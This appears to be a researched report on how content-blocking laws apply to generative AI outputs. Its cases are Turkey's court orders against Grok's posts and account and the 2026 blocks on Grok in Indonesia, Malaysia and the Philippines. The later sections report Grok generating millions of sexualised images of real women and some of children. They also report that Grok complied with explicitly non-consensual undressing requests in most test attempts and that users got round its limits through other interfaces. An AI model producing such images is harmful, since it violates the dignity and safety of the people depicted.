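# National content-blocking laws and the outputs of generative AI models

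## How blocking orders work and what changes when a model writes the content

Content-blocking laws let a state restrict access to online material, usually through blocking orders. A blocking order is a binding instruction from a court or authority to make specific content, an account or a whole service unavailable, usually within one country. Legislators wrote most of these laws with intermediaries in mind, meaning services such as social networks, hosts and search engines that carry or store what other people have made.

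A generative AI model answers a request either by producing text, images, audio or video (its output) or by declining the request (a refusal). States have begun to apply their content-blocking powers to these models. Turkish courts have issued orders against posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and China obliges providers to build refusals into their models. The Turkish orders concern existing posts, while the Chinese law governs how a model responds to future requests. Much of the difficulty in applying these powers to models comes from that difference.

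### An ordinary takedown, step by step

The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online, in force in the member states since June 2022, is a useful example because it specifies every step of the process, down to the form that the authority fills in. Each member state designates the authorities that may issue removal orders. These can be courts, police or administrative bodies, so an order need not go before a judge first. Outside terrorism, the national laws behind such orders "differ considerably", according to the preamble of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries.

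The authority must identify a legal ground that covers the material. The terrorism regulation covers material that incites terrorist offences (glorifying an attack can count), solicits people to commit them or to take part in a terrorist group, gives instruction in making weapons, or threatens an attack. Material published for journalism, research, art or education is exempt. On the form, the authority must tick the box for each ground that applies and give its reasons. It must also give the item's exact URL, with further details if the URL alone does not identify the item.

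Within one hour of receiving the order, the host must remove the content or disable access to it in all member states, and tell the authority when it did so. A host that has never had an order from that authority gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure, except in an emergency. The host must keep a copy of the content for six months in case the order is overturned. If it cannot comply for technical reasons that are not its fault, or because the order contains too little information, it must tell the authority, and the hour starts only once the obstacle is gone or the authority has clarified the order.

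The host or the user who posted the material can challenge the order in two ways. Within 48 hours, either can ask the authority in the host's home country to examine it. That authority has 72 hours to decide, and if it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the host restores the content. Either can also sue in the courts of the country that issued the order. The host must tell the user about the order so that they can challenge it, but the issuing authority can prohibit this for six weeks, and then for another six, on grounds of public security.

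A host that systematically or persistently misses the deadline faces fines of up to 4% of its global turnover. A host can also lose its safe harbour, a legal rule that shields an intermediary from liability for users' content if it meets set conditions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host is not liable for illegal content that users store if it does not actually know of the content, or if it removes the content expeditiously once it does. An order that names a URL and explains the illegality will normally give the host that knowledge, so a host that ignores the order risks liability for the post itself as well as the penalty for disobedience. The Act rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

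If a service keeps refusing, the state can use a service block, which cuts off the country's access to a whole website or app, usually through internet providers. Peers (2026) describes the threshold for this in the EU's Digital Services Act as very high: essentially, the service must refuse to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved. In Ireland, the media regulator can apply to the High Court for an order requiring internet providers to block a service whose infringement continues, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. Other states block more readily. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (October 2025) lists Russia, Turkey and China among the countries that have blocked AI services entirely.

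### From removing an item to restricting a behaviour

Suppose a court finds that a post falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes and orders the platform to remove the post at a given address. After the platform removes it, anyone can confirm this by opening the link. If a chatbot makes the same accusation when a user asks what the mayor is known for, the accusation appears in that user's private conversation. The provider could delete it, but the next person to ask might get the accusation in different words or a harmless summary of the mayor's career.

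The court presumably wants the model to stop making the accusation, which means restricting its behaviour rather than removing an item. Removal is a single act, but a restriction on behaviour applies to requests that nobody has made yet, in every phrasing and language. Somebody has to decide in advance which requests it covers, for example whether the chatbot should still answer a user who asks what the court case was about. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that such restrictions grow with every new prompt because they attach to requests rather than items, whereas a platform polices a fixed stock of posts.

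The standard order does not fit the output of a generative model. The Digital Services Act sets conditions for orders against "one or more specific items of illegal content", and each order must contain clear information for locating the item, such as a URL. An authority that wanted to stop a model's output would have no location to give. If the terrorism regulation applied, the provider could answer that it lacked the information to comply, and the one-hour deadline for removing the content would not start.

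The Digital Services Act leaves courts free to require a provider to "terminate or prevent an infringement", and "prevent" could probably cover an order about future outputs. The terrorism regulation goes further by letting the home authority declare a host "exposed" to terrorist content after as few as two final removal orders in 12 months. The host must then take measures to protect its service, but it chooses the measures, and the authority cannot demand general monitoring or automated tools. Those limits seem hard to maintain for chatbots, because a provider can keep a claim out of its model's answers only by applying automated means to every conversation in which the claim might come up.

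Checking compliance is harder too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a study of how European and British regulators might supervise such systems, describes a generative model's precise response as unpredictable and irreproducible. This is slightly too strong, since a provider that has kept the full input and settings can often reproduce the text, but a regulator outside the company usually cannot. A single test therefore proves little, because the next answer may be different. The regulator has to ask the question many times, in many forms, and decide what failure rate to tolerate. A removal order requires no such decision, because the regulator can simply check whether the link still works.

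### Author or carrier

The safe harbour also covers a host only for information "provided by" a user, and it is doubtful that a user provides a chatbot's answer. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) quotes a 2023 argument by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that users request information from a model, but the model produces the text. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that a service can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting users' material. Writing the material looks like a bigger departure from neutrality than promoting it.

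Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for outputs but think a service like ChatGPT is a host in other respects. Users supply their own prompts, which the service has to store for the conversation to continue. Paying users can also build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and publish them for others to use. Much like a post, a custom GPT has an author other than the provider, stays available, and can be taken down by the provider. A conversation shared by link comes close to this too, since it has an address that anyone with the link can open.

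Providers have tried to settle the question by contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of service of generative AI products, found that the terms make the user solely responsible for outputs. It objects that an output comes from both the user's input and a model that the company alone determines. The objection seems right as a matter of fairness to consumers. In any case, a contract between a company and its customer does not bind a court hearing a third party's complaint, such as the mayor's.

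If a court treats the provider as the author, the provider can no longer safely wait for an order before acting, because it may be liable from the first unlawful answer. It also escapes duties that apply only to intermediaries, since the Digital Services Act covers no other kind of service. Some regulators have avoided deciding whether the provider is an author or a host by using a different law. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because its outputs included personal data without a legal ground. Under data protection law, the company that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the result, so the authority did not need to decide whether OpenAI was a host.

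A provider that is liable from its model's first answer has reason to be cautious, because a forbidden answer may lead to a lawsuit and a wrongful refusal rarely does. For this reason, the Global Network Initiative warns governments that if they shift liability for AI-generated content to intermediaries, the intermediaries may censor more than the law requires.

### Who can see a refusal

When a platform deletes a post, the author notices, readers find a dead link, and researchers can count the deletions. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform must also tell the author about the order, the reasons for it and the territory it covers. When a model refuses to write something, only the user who receives the refusal sees it, as Liu and colleagues note. A duty to notify the author does not help, because the suppressed text was never written and has no author.

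Even that one user may not learn much, because a required refusal, one that a law, regulator or court obliges the provider to build in, can look exactly like a refusal the company chose. The model may also deflect, changing the subject or answering evasively without openly declining. Liu and colleagues call deflection a form of control that is easier to practise than to detect, and anyone who counts only open refusals will miss it. They add that a model's restrictions can affect tasks that content moderation never covered, such as drafting a letter, translating a leaflet or planning a meeting.

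### Five places where a restriction can apply

A state that wants to suppress an output, or a provider that has to comply, can act at five points between the model and the reader. These points differ in who controls them, how much lawful material is suppressed along with the unlawful, and whether people in other countries are affected.

| Place | Who controls it | Precision | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
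| Published copy of an output | The platform that hosts the copy | One item | Only if the platform deletes it worldwide |
| Account or app | The platform or app store that carries it, or the provider | Everything from that account or app | Only if the withdrawal is worldwide |
| Filter or system instruction tied to the user's location | The provider that runs the model as a service | A topic or type of request, with errors at the edges | None, apart from mistakes about location |
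| The model's weights | The developer; after an open release, anyone with a copy | A learned tendency, with side effects | Every user of every copy |
| The network | Internet providers, on the state's instruction | The whole service | None |

Older blocking laws work as intended on published copies of a model's output. Grok replies to users in public on the social network X, so a court can list the addresses of its posts. The platform can then delete them everywhere or use geo-blocking, which withholds content only from users who appear to be in a given country. The Digital Services Act limits an order's territory to what is strictly necessary for its aim. This approach fails for a standalone chatbot that answers each user in private, doesn't search the live web and doesn't let users share answers within the service, because the only published copies are those that users post elsewhere. Removing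 a copy, wherever it is, also doesn't prevent the model from generating the same content again.

Suspending a chatbot's account or app stops it from repeating unlawful content but also blocks its lawful answers. If a court blocks an account over ten unlawful posts, users also lose the chatbot's answers about football and tax forms. According to the preamble to the Digital Services Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, the intermediary liability part of its online edition, orders should generally go to the provider with the technical and operational ability to act against the specific item, so that lawful material stays available. By that standard, an account-wide order needs some explanation when the platform could have removed just the ten posts. A custom GPT is an easier case, because the provider can withdraw it and leave the rest of the service running.

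Filters and system instructions both sit outside the model, in the software that runs it. A system instruction is standing text that the provider places before every conversation, and it might tell the model not to discuss a certain court case with users in a certain country. A filter is a separate program that checks the request or the draft answer and stops it if it matches a forbidden category. Both can vary by country, usually according to the user's internet address, so users can often get past them with a virtual private network (a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else). A filter against the bribery accusation may also block a news summary of the mayor's libel case, while a narrower one will miss the accusation in another language. The great advantage of both methods is that the provider can switch them off, which is about the closest a chatbot gets to restoring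 a deleted post. If an appeal court annuls the order, the provider can lift the restriction the same day.

The weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, are much harder to adjust. A developer can train a model to decline a subject, but the model learns only a tendency, which may extend to related subjects. The same weights normally serve every country, so one government's restriction reaches users everywhere unless the developer trains a separate version. According to Liu and colleagues, a restriction in the weights also carries over to every later copy and adaptation, whereas one in the provider's own software binds only that provider's service. The Global Network Initiative urges governments to be especially careful about restrictions in the weights, because retraining is difficult and harm to rights may be hard to undo. It also considers limits on what goes into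 a model more likely to have disproportionate effects than limits on what comes out.

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, other people can train a built-in refusal out of their copies, and the developer cannot add a new one to copies already in circulation. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, recommends that companies keep models on their own servers, partly because central control lets them moderate and react after launch. It also concludes that hosting a model outside Germany and offering it only in other countries does not guarantee immunity from German criminal law. A developer could therefore be liable for copies it cannot change.

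The remaining option is to block access at the network level. Because most web traffic is encrypted, an internet provider can generally see which service a customer is using but not what the customer asked. It can therefore block the whole chatbot but not individual answers. The block does not affect users abroad, and users at home can often evade it with a virtual private network. It also does not affect an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded and runs on their own computer.

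### The human rights test

International human rights law sets a standard for all of these restrictions. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to limit expression only under a three-part test, which the Global Network Initiative sets out from the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34. The first requirement is legality, meaning that the limit must rest on a public law precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. Second, the limit must pursue one of the legitimate aims listed in the Covenant, which are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Third, the limit must be necessary and proportionate, so the state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and must use the least intrusive instrument that would work. An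 order to geo-block one defamatory post can meet all three requirements if the law behind it is sound. A refusal built into a model's weights is harder to justify. Users who get an evasive answer may never learn that a rule exists, which is a problem for legality, and proportionality is difficult to defend when the same refusal applies to people in countries that have no such law.

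## Turkey's court orders against Grok's posts and account

Anyone on X can ask Grok a question by mentioning its account in a post, and the chatbot replies publicly. In early July 2025, some of its replies in Turkish insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. xAI had temporarily lifted Grok's filters on politically sensitive topics, according to *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, a report by the Istanbul news site Bianet. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison.

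The Ankara chief prosecutor's office opened an investigation and asked a court to restrict the material. On 9 July the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara, one of the courts that rule on such measures during investigations, approved the request. The telecommunications regulator, BTK, then carried out the order.

### Fifty posts or the whole chatbot

Press accounts differ on what the order covered. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described a ban on access to the chatbot from Turkey. Reason magazine's *Brickbat* went further and reported that people in Turkey could no longer use Grok in browsers or apps. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* instead described a block on "some content", about 50 posts, and cited the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, as saying that Turkey had not imposed a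 total ban but would if necessary.

Reuters was right that the court blocked particular posts, not all of Grok. *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a chapter of the 2025 report by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), an Istanbul group that records Turkish blocking decisions, says that decision 2025/8170 covered 50 posts. X deleted some of them and geo-blocked the rest in Turkey. Reuters took its figure from Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who also co-wrote İFÖD's report, so the two sources are not independent on the number. The minister's statement is independent evidence that there was no total ban, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* reported some days later that Grok was still accessible in Turkey. Bianet mentions a separate July order against Grok as a whole, which was not carried out, but İFÖD's chapter does not list one.

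The order was an ordinary takedown of text that a machine had written, and it did not restrict what Grok could write next. A ban would have cut Turkish users off from all of Grok's answers.

### Article 8/A

The order rested on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's main internet law. Parliament added the article in March 2015 for urgent cases. It permits blocking or removal to protect life, the safety of people and property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. A judge can issue the order, or the president of BTK can issue it before a judge rules, at the request of the Presidency or a ministry. BTK must then submit its decision to a criminal judgeship of peace within 24 hours, and the judge has another 48 hours to rule. Internet providers and the services carrying the material must comply at once, and within four hours at the latest.

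The EU's terrorism regulation gives a host only one hour to remove content, but it covers a much narrower class of material than Article 8/A, which does not mention insults. The Ankara court relied on national security and public order, though it is hard to see how rude replies from a chatbot endanger national security.

Courts are supposed to block the specific address, and may block a whole site only if blocking the address is technically impossible or would not stop the violation. In its 2019 *BirGün* judgment, the Constitutional Court limited the article to content that is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. In *Artı Media* in 2023, it found that the article itself caused the rights violation and asked parliament to rewrite it, which parliament has not done. İFÖD found that judges applied the 2019 standard in none of the 1,388 decisions it identified from 2020 to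 2025.

İFÖD is a campaigning organisation, and its founders have challenges to Article 8/A pending at the European Court of Human Rights, but its figures are the only ones available because the Turkish authorities publish none. According to İFÖD's *Conclusion and General Assessment*, Turkey had blocked 1,505,484 websites and domain names by the end of 2025, including 232,441 that year. BTK's president ordered 84.6% of the 2025 blocks.

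That total is a poor guide to political censorship because more than half of the sites blocked in 2025 were gambling and betting sites. The Article 8/A figures are a better guide. İFÖD identified 71 decisions covering 828 addresses in 2024, and 179 covering more than 6,300 in 2025. The 2025 decisions covered 995 entire X accounts, up from 20 in 2024, and 1,592 individual X posts. Grok's 50 posts were about 3% of those posts.

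### The order against Grok's account

On 11 September 2025, İFÖD reported an order against Grok's entire X account in its blocking database, EngelliWeb. Nazli (2025) covered the report the same day in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. The order cited Article 8/A and the same two grounds, national security and public order. Neither the court that issued it nor the date of the decision is publicly known.

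X does not appear to have complied with the order against Grok's account at any point. The account was still accessible from Turkey on 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns*. İFÖD's report, published in July 2026, states that X had withheld neither Grok's account nor that of Ask Perplexity, another AI service that Turkey targeted in the same month. The order was still unenforced in August 2026, according to *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group that follows Turkey.

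The authorities sent the order to internet providers, which can block all of X but not a single account, so enforcement depended on X. The company usually complies quickly. After police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, Turkey ordered blocks on 985 X accounts within weeks, and X quickly hid many of them from Turkish users. İmamoğlu's account, with 9.7 million followers, was among those Turkey blocked. The orders against these accounts relied on the same article, so a legal difference does not explain why X treated Grok differently. A commercial motive seems more likely, since X and Grok both belong to Musk's xAI.

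Complying with the order to block Grok's account would not have removed Grok from Turkey either. According to Bianet, users would have lost the public replies they get by mentioning Grok in a post, but the chatbot built into X would have kept working. Users could therefore still have received private answers from Grok, whatever their content.

### From insults to allegations against officials

Turkish courts have also blocked Grok's posts in cases unrelated to swearing. Expression Interrupted, a press freedom monitoring platform, counted at least 12 blocked posts in four cases, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. The count excludes the 50 posts from July 2025, so the known total is at least 62.

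| Date | Target | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 posts | Civil service job for a deputy minister's relative, allegedly without the required exam |
| July 2025 | 50 posts | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values |
| September 2025 | Grok's account (not enforced) | National security and public order; no details known |
| December 2025 | 3 posts | Alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy culture minister |
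| March 2026 | 3 posts | Alleged irregularities in a university appointment |
| August 2026 | 2 posts | Alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to an MP's wife |

If the February date is correct, Turkish courts were blocking Grok's posts five months before the order that the press and Akdeniz called a world first.

In the December case, an Istanbul court ordered blocks on 177 news reports and social media posts about the deputy minister, Batuhan Mumcu. They included posts by an opposition MP and a journalist, and Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* notes that they also included content from Grok. The court treated Grok's replies as more copies of the story. It did not need to decide whether xAI was their author or X only their carrier, because an Article 8/A order applies to a web address regardless of who wrote the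 text there.

The government defends its insult laws as protecting the dignity of the office. In July that argument had some force. The posts were vulgar abuse, xAI itself was removing what it called inappropriate content, and an order listing 50 addresses is about as narrow as a court could make. Critics reply that the authorities use these laws to stifle dissent, and İFÖD calls the July posts satirical and critical. Even if the government is right about the abusive posts, its argument does not extend to the other cases. If a claim that a minister's relative skipped an exam is false, the relative can sue, but treating the claim as a threat to national security would mean treating any embarrassment to an official as one.

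İFÖD argues persuasively that such cases end up under Article 8/A, the national security provision, because Article 9 of the same law is no longer available. Officials used to handle complaints about reputation under Article 9, which protected personality rights, until the Constitutional Court annulled it with effect from October 2024.

Two experts quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom worry about future restrictions. The lawyer Faruk Çayır argues that chatbots now compile and repeat so much public information that stopping them from answering questions on a subject could amount to preventive censorship. The media scholar Ceren Sözeri stresses the public's right to information about people in power. Each known order covers existing posts or an account, so none goes as far as Çayır fears.

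### What blocking a post achieves

An order against a post reduces its audience. A reply under a popular post can reach many people who never asked Grok anything, and once X withholds it, people in Turkey can no longer see it. But any user can ask Grok the same question again and get a new reply at a new address, which the order does not cover.

Turkish courts have dealt with reappearing content before. When they blocked the left-wing news site Sendika.org, its editors reopened it under a new numbered address, and the courts blocked that too. Between April and August 2017, they blocked 48 of these addresses. The courts could keep pursuing the site because its editors had to register a domain and move their readers each time. Grok's answers would be harder to pursue because anyone can prompt a repeat with one question, and the courts would first have to find the reply.

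The blocks on the 177 reports and posts in the Mumcu case could damage Grok's future answers more than the blocks on its own three posts. Grok draws on material available online, and İFÖD found that news sites mostly remove articles when ordered to, which would leave Grok with less to summarise.

Grok's behaviour changed in July because of a decision by xAI. The company announced that it had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which means checking replies before anyone can read them. AP presents this as a response to the wider controversy over Grok's update, so the Turkish order may have contributed little. Uraloğlu's threat of a total ban probably mattered more than the list of posts, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines later imposed bans of that kind on Grok. xAI's fix did not stop Grok from repeating allegations about Turkish officials, as the orders of 2026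 show.

### New deadlines and bills that name AI

Turkey has since amended Law No. 5651 through Law No. 7578 of 22 April 2026, which is best known for barring children under 15 from social media. From 1 November 2026, social networks with more than ten million daily users must carry out urgent Article 8/A orders within one hour. They must also take "all necessary measures" to prevent the republication of content that the authorities have blocked or removed. A network that fails to do so risks fines of up to 3% of global turnover, advertising bans and a slowdown of its service by up to 90%.

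As İFÖD describes it, the law does not name AI outputs, but the duty not to allow republication of blocked content could affect Grok more than any of the orders so far. If Grok repeats a blocked sentence word for word, X has arguably allowed its republication. It is less clear whether a paraphrase would count. X could avoid the risk by stopping Grok from discussing the matter, but then an order against one post would in effect require Grok to refuse the whole topic.

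No Turkish bill that names AI has become law so far. In September 2025 Halil Öztürk, an MP from the nationalist MHP, submitted a bill that would require removal within six hours of AI content that violates personal rights or threatens public security. Penalties for noncompliance would include prison and fines of up to 10 million lira, according to *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025), a notice by the Turkish free-expression initiative Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim. Bill 2/3358, introduced on 7 November 2025, has the same deadline. According to the law firm Moroğlu Arseven's summary, *Draft Law Proposing Amendments to Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence*, it would make content providers and AI developers jointly responsible for meeting the deadline. It would also require a permanent label on deepfakes, with fines of 500,000 to 5 million lira for omitting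 it.

The bill's six-hour deadline adds little pressure, since Article 8/A already allows only four hours. Two other changes are larger. The bill would restore personality rights as a ground for fast blocking, at least for AI content, after the Constitutional Court struck down Article 9. It would also apply to developers directly. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Artificial Intelligence Bill of Law Is on the Agenda*, a developer's penalty would rise by half if the system's design or training made the offence possible. That rule would give developers a reason to change the model itself, which no Turkish order has yet required.

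Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* lists Bill 2/3358 as under deliberation. The government's own plans look narrower. In November 2026, the Justice Ministry was considering mandatory labels for AI-generated images and audio in its next judicial reform package, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content*.

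## How Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok until its safeguards changed

Turkey's transport minister only threatened to block Grok as a whole, but Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did so in January 2026 because people were using the chatbot to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The three governments wanted Grok to stop producing such images and restored access within about three weeks, after X and xAI promised new safeguards.

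### The images and two estimates of their number

Grok's image generator, Grok Imagine, came out in the summer of 2025 and had a "spicy mode" for adult content (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). On 29 December X added a feature for altering real photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and get the result as a public post in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists the four steps that making such a fake used to take: finding a tool, uploading the photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X it took one request. Demand surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

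In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They analysed 525,000 of the images, using one AI model to identify those showing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

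The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which suggests a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That total includes images of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 across the whole period. Because that estimate rests on so few images, the true figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

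Both estimates count sexualised images, whether or not the person depicted consented. The Center's definition includes swimwear, so if a woman asked Grok to edit her own photograph to put her in a bikini, the image would count. Musk also has a long-running legal dispute with the Center, which he sued in 2023. But the newspaper, working separately and with a different method, also arrived at a figure in the millions.

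A list of addresses like the Ankara court's would have been useless at this volume. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image often still opened at its direct address.

### Three blocks within a week

| Country | Authority | Legal basis | Block | Access restored |
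|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | 10 January | 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | National Telecommunications Commission (NTC), at the request of the technology department (DICT) | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 | 16 January | 21 January |

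Indonesia acted first. Alexander Sabar, head of digital supervision at Komdigi, had concluded from an initial review that Grok lacked adequate settings to stop people from turning real photographs into pornography, according to Literasi Hukum's *Komdigi Temporarily Suspends Access to Grok on X*. The minister, Meutya Hafid, then announced a temporary block on the Grok application and summoned X to explain itself. Regulation 5, which is not specific to AI, makes operators of online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems and lets the ministry block those services. In July 2022 the ministry used it to block PayPal, Yahoo, Steam and five other sites for not registering with the government, according to a 2023 court brief by the International Commission of Jurists.

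The same regulation gives operators a safe harbour for user-generated content if they moderate it, remove prohibited material and give user information to the authorities. Literasi Hukum observes that the safe harbour fits Grok poorly, since the platform also supplies the tool that makes the images. Like the Istanbul court in the Mumcu case, Komdigi did not have to decide whether xAI was the author of the images or only their host.

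Before restricting Grok, Malaysia's MCMC sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective technical safeguards. The notices cited Section 233 of the 1998 Act, which covers obscene and grossly offensive content online (TechNode Global, 2026). X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to the Malaysian news agency Bernama, the MCMC found that X had written mainly about its tool for reporting posts and had not addressed the risks in Grok's design and operation. Reporting a post can only lead to the removal of an image that already exists. The MCMC said it would keep the restriction until effective safeguards were in place.

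The Philippine government announced its block on 15 January, hours after X published a second, stricter set of limits on Grok. Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the country's cybercrime centre (CICC), said X's pledge would not affect the decision, according to Newswav's *PH plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. The NTC granted the DICT's request in less than 24 hours. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reports that officials had no recorded local case. The DICT's secretary, Henry Aguda, defended the block as preventive. The block had a weaker legal basis than Malaysia's. The Cybercrime Prevention Act once had a blocking clause, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2014 because it let the justice department restrict data without a judge's approval. The DICT relied instead on the Act's content offences and the state's general mandate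 to suppress illegal uses of technology.

None of the three governments blocked X itself, so the pictures already posted there stayed up unless X removed them. In the Philippines, where the block is best documented, internet providers cut off Grok's own website and app, and customers of one large provider, Globe, got a security warning when they opened grok.com. Grok inside X still worked, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026), although some users of X's mobile app saw connection errors. The block therefore missed at least part of the service where the scandal had happened. The Malaysian restriction may have reached further. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said only that it applied to Grok and not to X, as Bernama reported, but The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) describes it as covering the Grok application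 on X. Blocking Grok completely would have needed X's cooperation, as the order against Grok's account in Turkey did.

### What X and xAI changed

xAI's first response came before any of the blocks. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok, according to TechSpot. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by long-pressing a picture in the app, and the standalone Grok app did not change at all.

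On 14 January X announced further measures. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user worldwide. X would also geo-block the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, through the Grok account and Grok within X, in jurisdictions "where it's illegal" (quoted by DW). X did not list those jurisdictions, but TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one.

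The geo-block does not stop users in countries where such images are legal from generating them, even from a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that the Associated Press could still generate images of people in bikinis the next morning with a free account in California.

### The terms of return

At a press conference, Aguda told xAI, "If you protect the Philippines, we'll unblock that," and added that the company could then use his country as a reference elsewhere, according to Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. The Philippines lifted the block on 21 January, though some accounts say 23 January because the DICT confirmed it that day. xAI had agreed to remove Grok's features for making deepfakes and pornography from the local market, according to The Sun Daily's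 *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this was new. According to Delumen's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (2026), regulators cited X's worldwide ban on editing people into revealing clothing as one of the corrective steps, but X had announced that ban before the block began. Paraiso said officials had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. The DICT, the CICC and the NTC now monitor what Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) calls xAI's "self-policing and regulatory commitments".

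Malaysia's communications ministry and the MCMC met X on 21 January. The MCMC had objected that X's earlier replies dealt only with reporting, not prevention. X confirmed that it had put additional preventive measures in place, and the MCMC lifted the restriction on 23 January, warning that it would deal strictly with any breach of Malaysian law.

Indonesia kept Grok blocked the longest and asked the most of X. X sent Komdigi a written commitment to stronger technical safeguards, limits on access to some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. Komdigi then began restoring access on 1 February. Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to Marketing-Interactive's *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause*. Komdigi says it verifies the measures continuously and can block Grok again if it finds violations.

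The announced terms do not specify how often Grok may fail before a government treats the promise as broken. Evidence of failures began to appear almost at once, but there is no sign that any of the three countries has blocked Grok again.

### Whether the safeguards worked

The change was most visible on Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

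According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and often told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and in 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, but with so few attempts, chance could explain the drop. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all of the same or nearly identical requests, so refusing was technically feasible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and some of the pictures may have been legal where they were made.

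*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is limited evidence about the safeguards, because sexual images of invented adults are lawful in many countries. More usefully, the group found that users could get around the limits through Grok's website or Grok Imagine.

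Fontana and colleagues have best measured what happened later on X. Using ten accounts, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged conversations in which a user explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. A human annotator then confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

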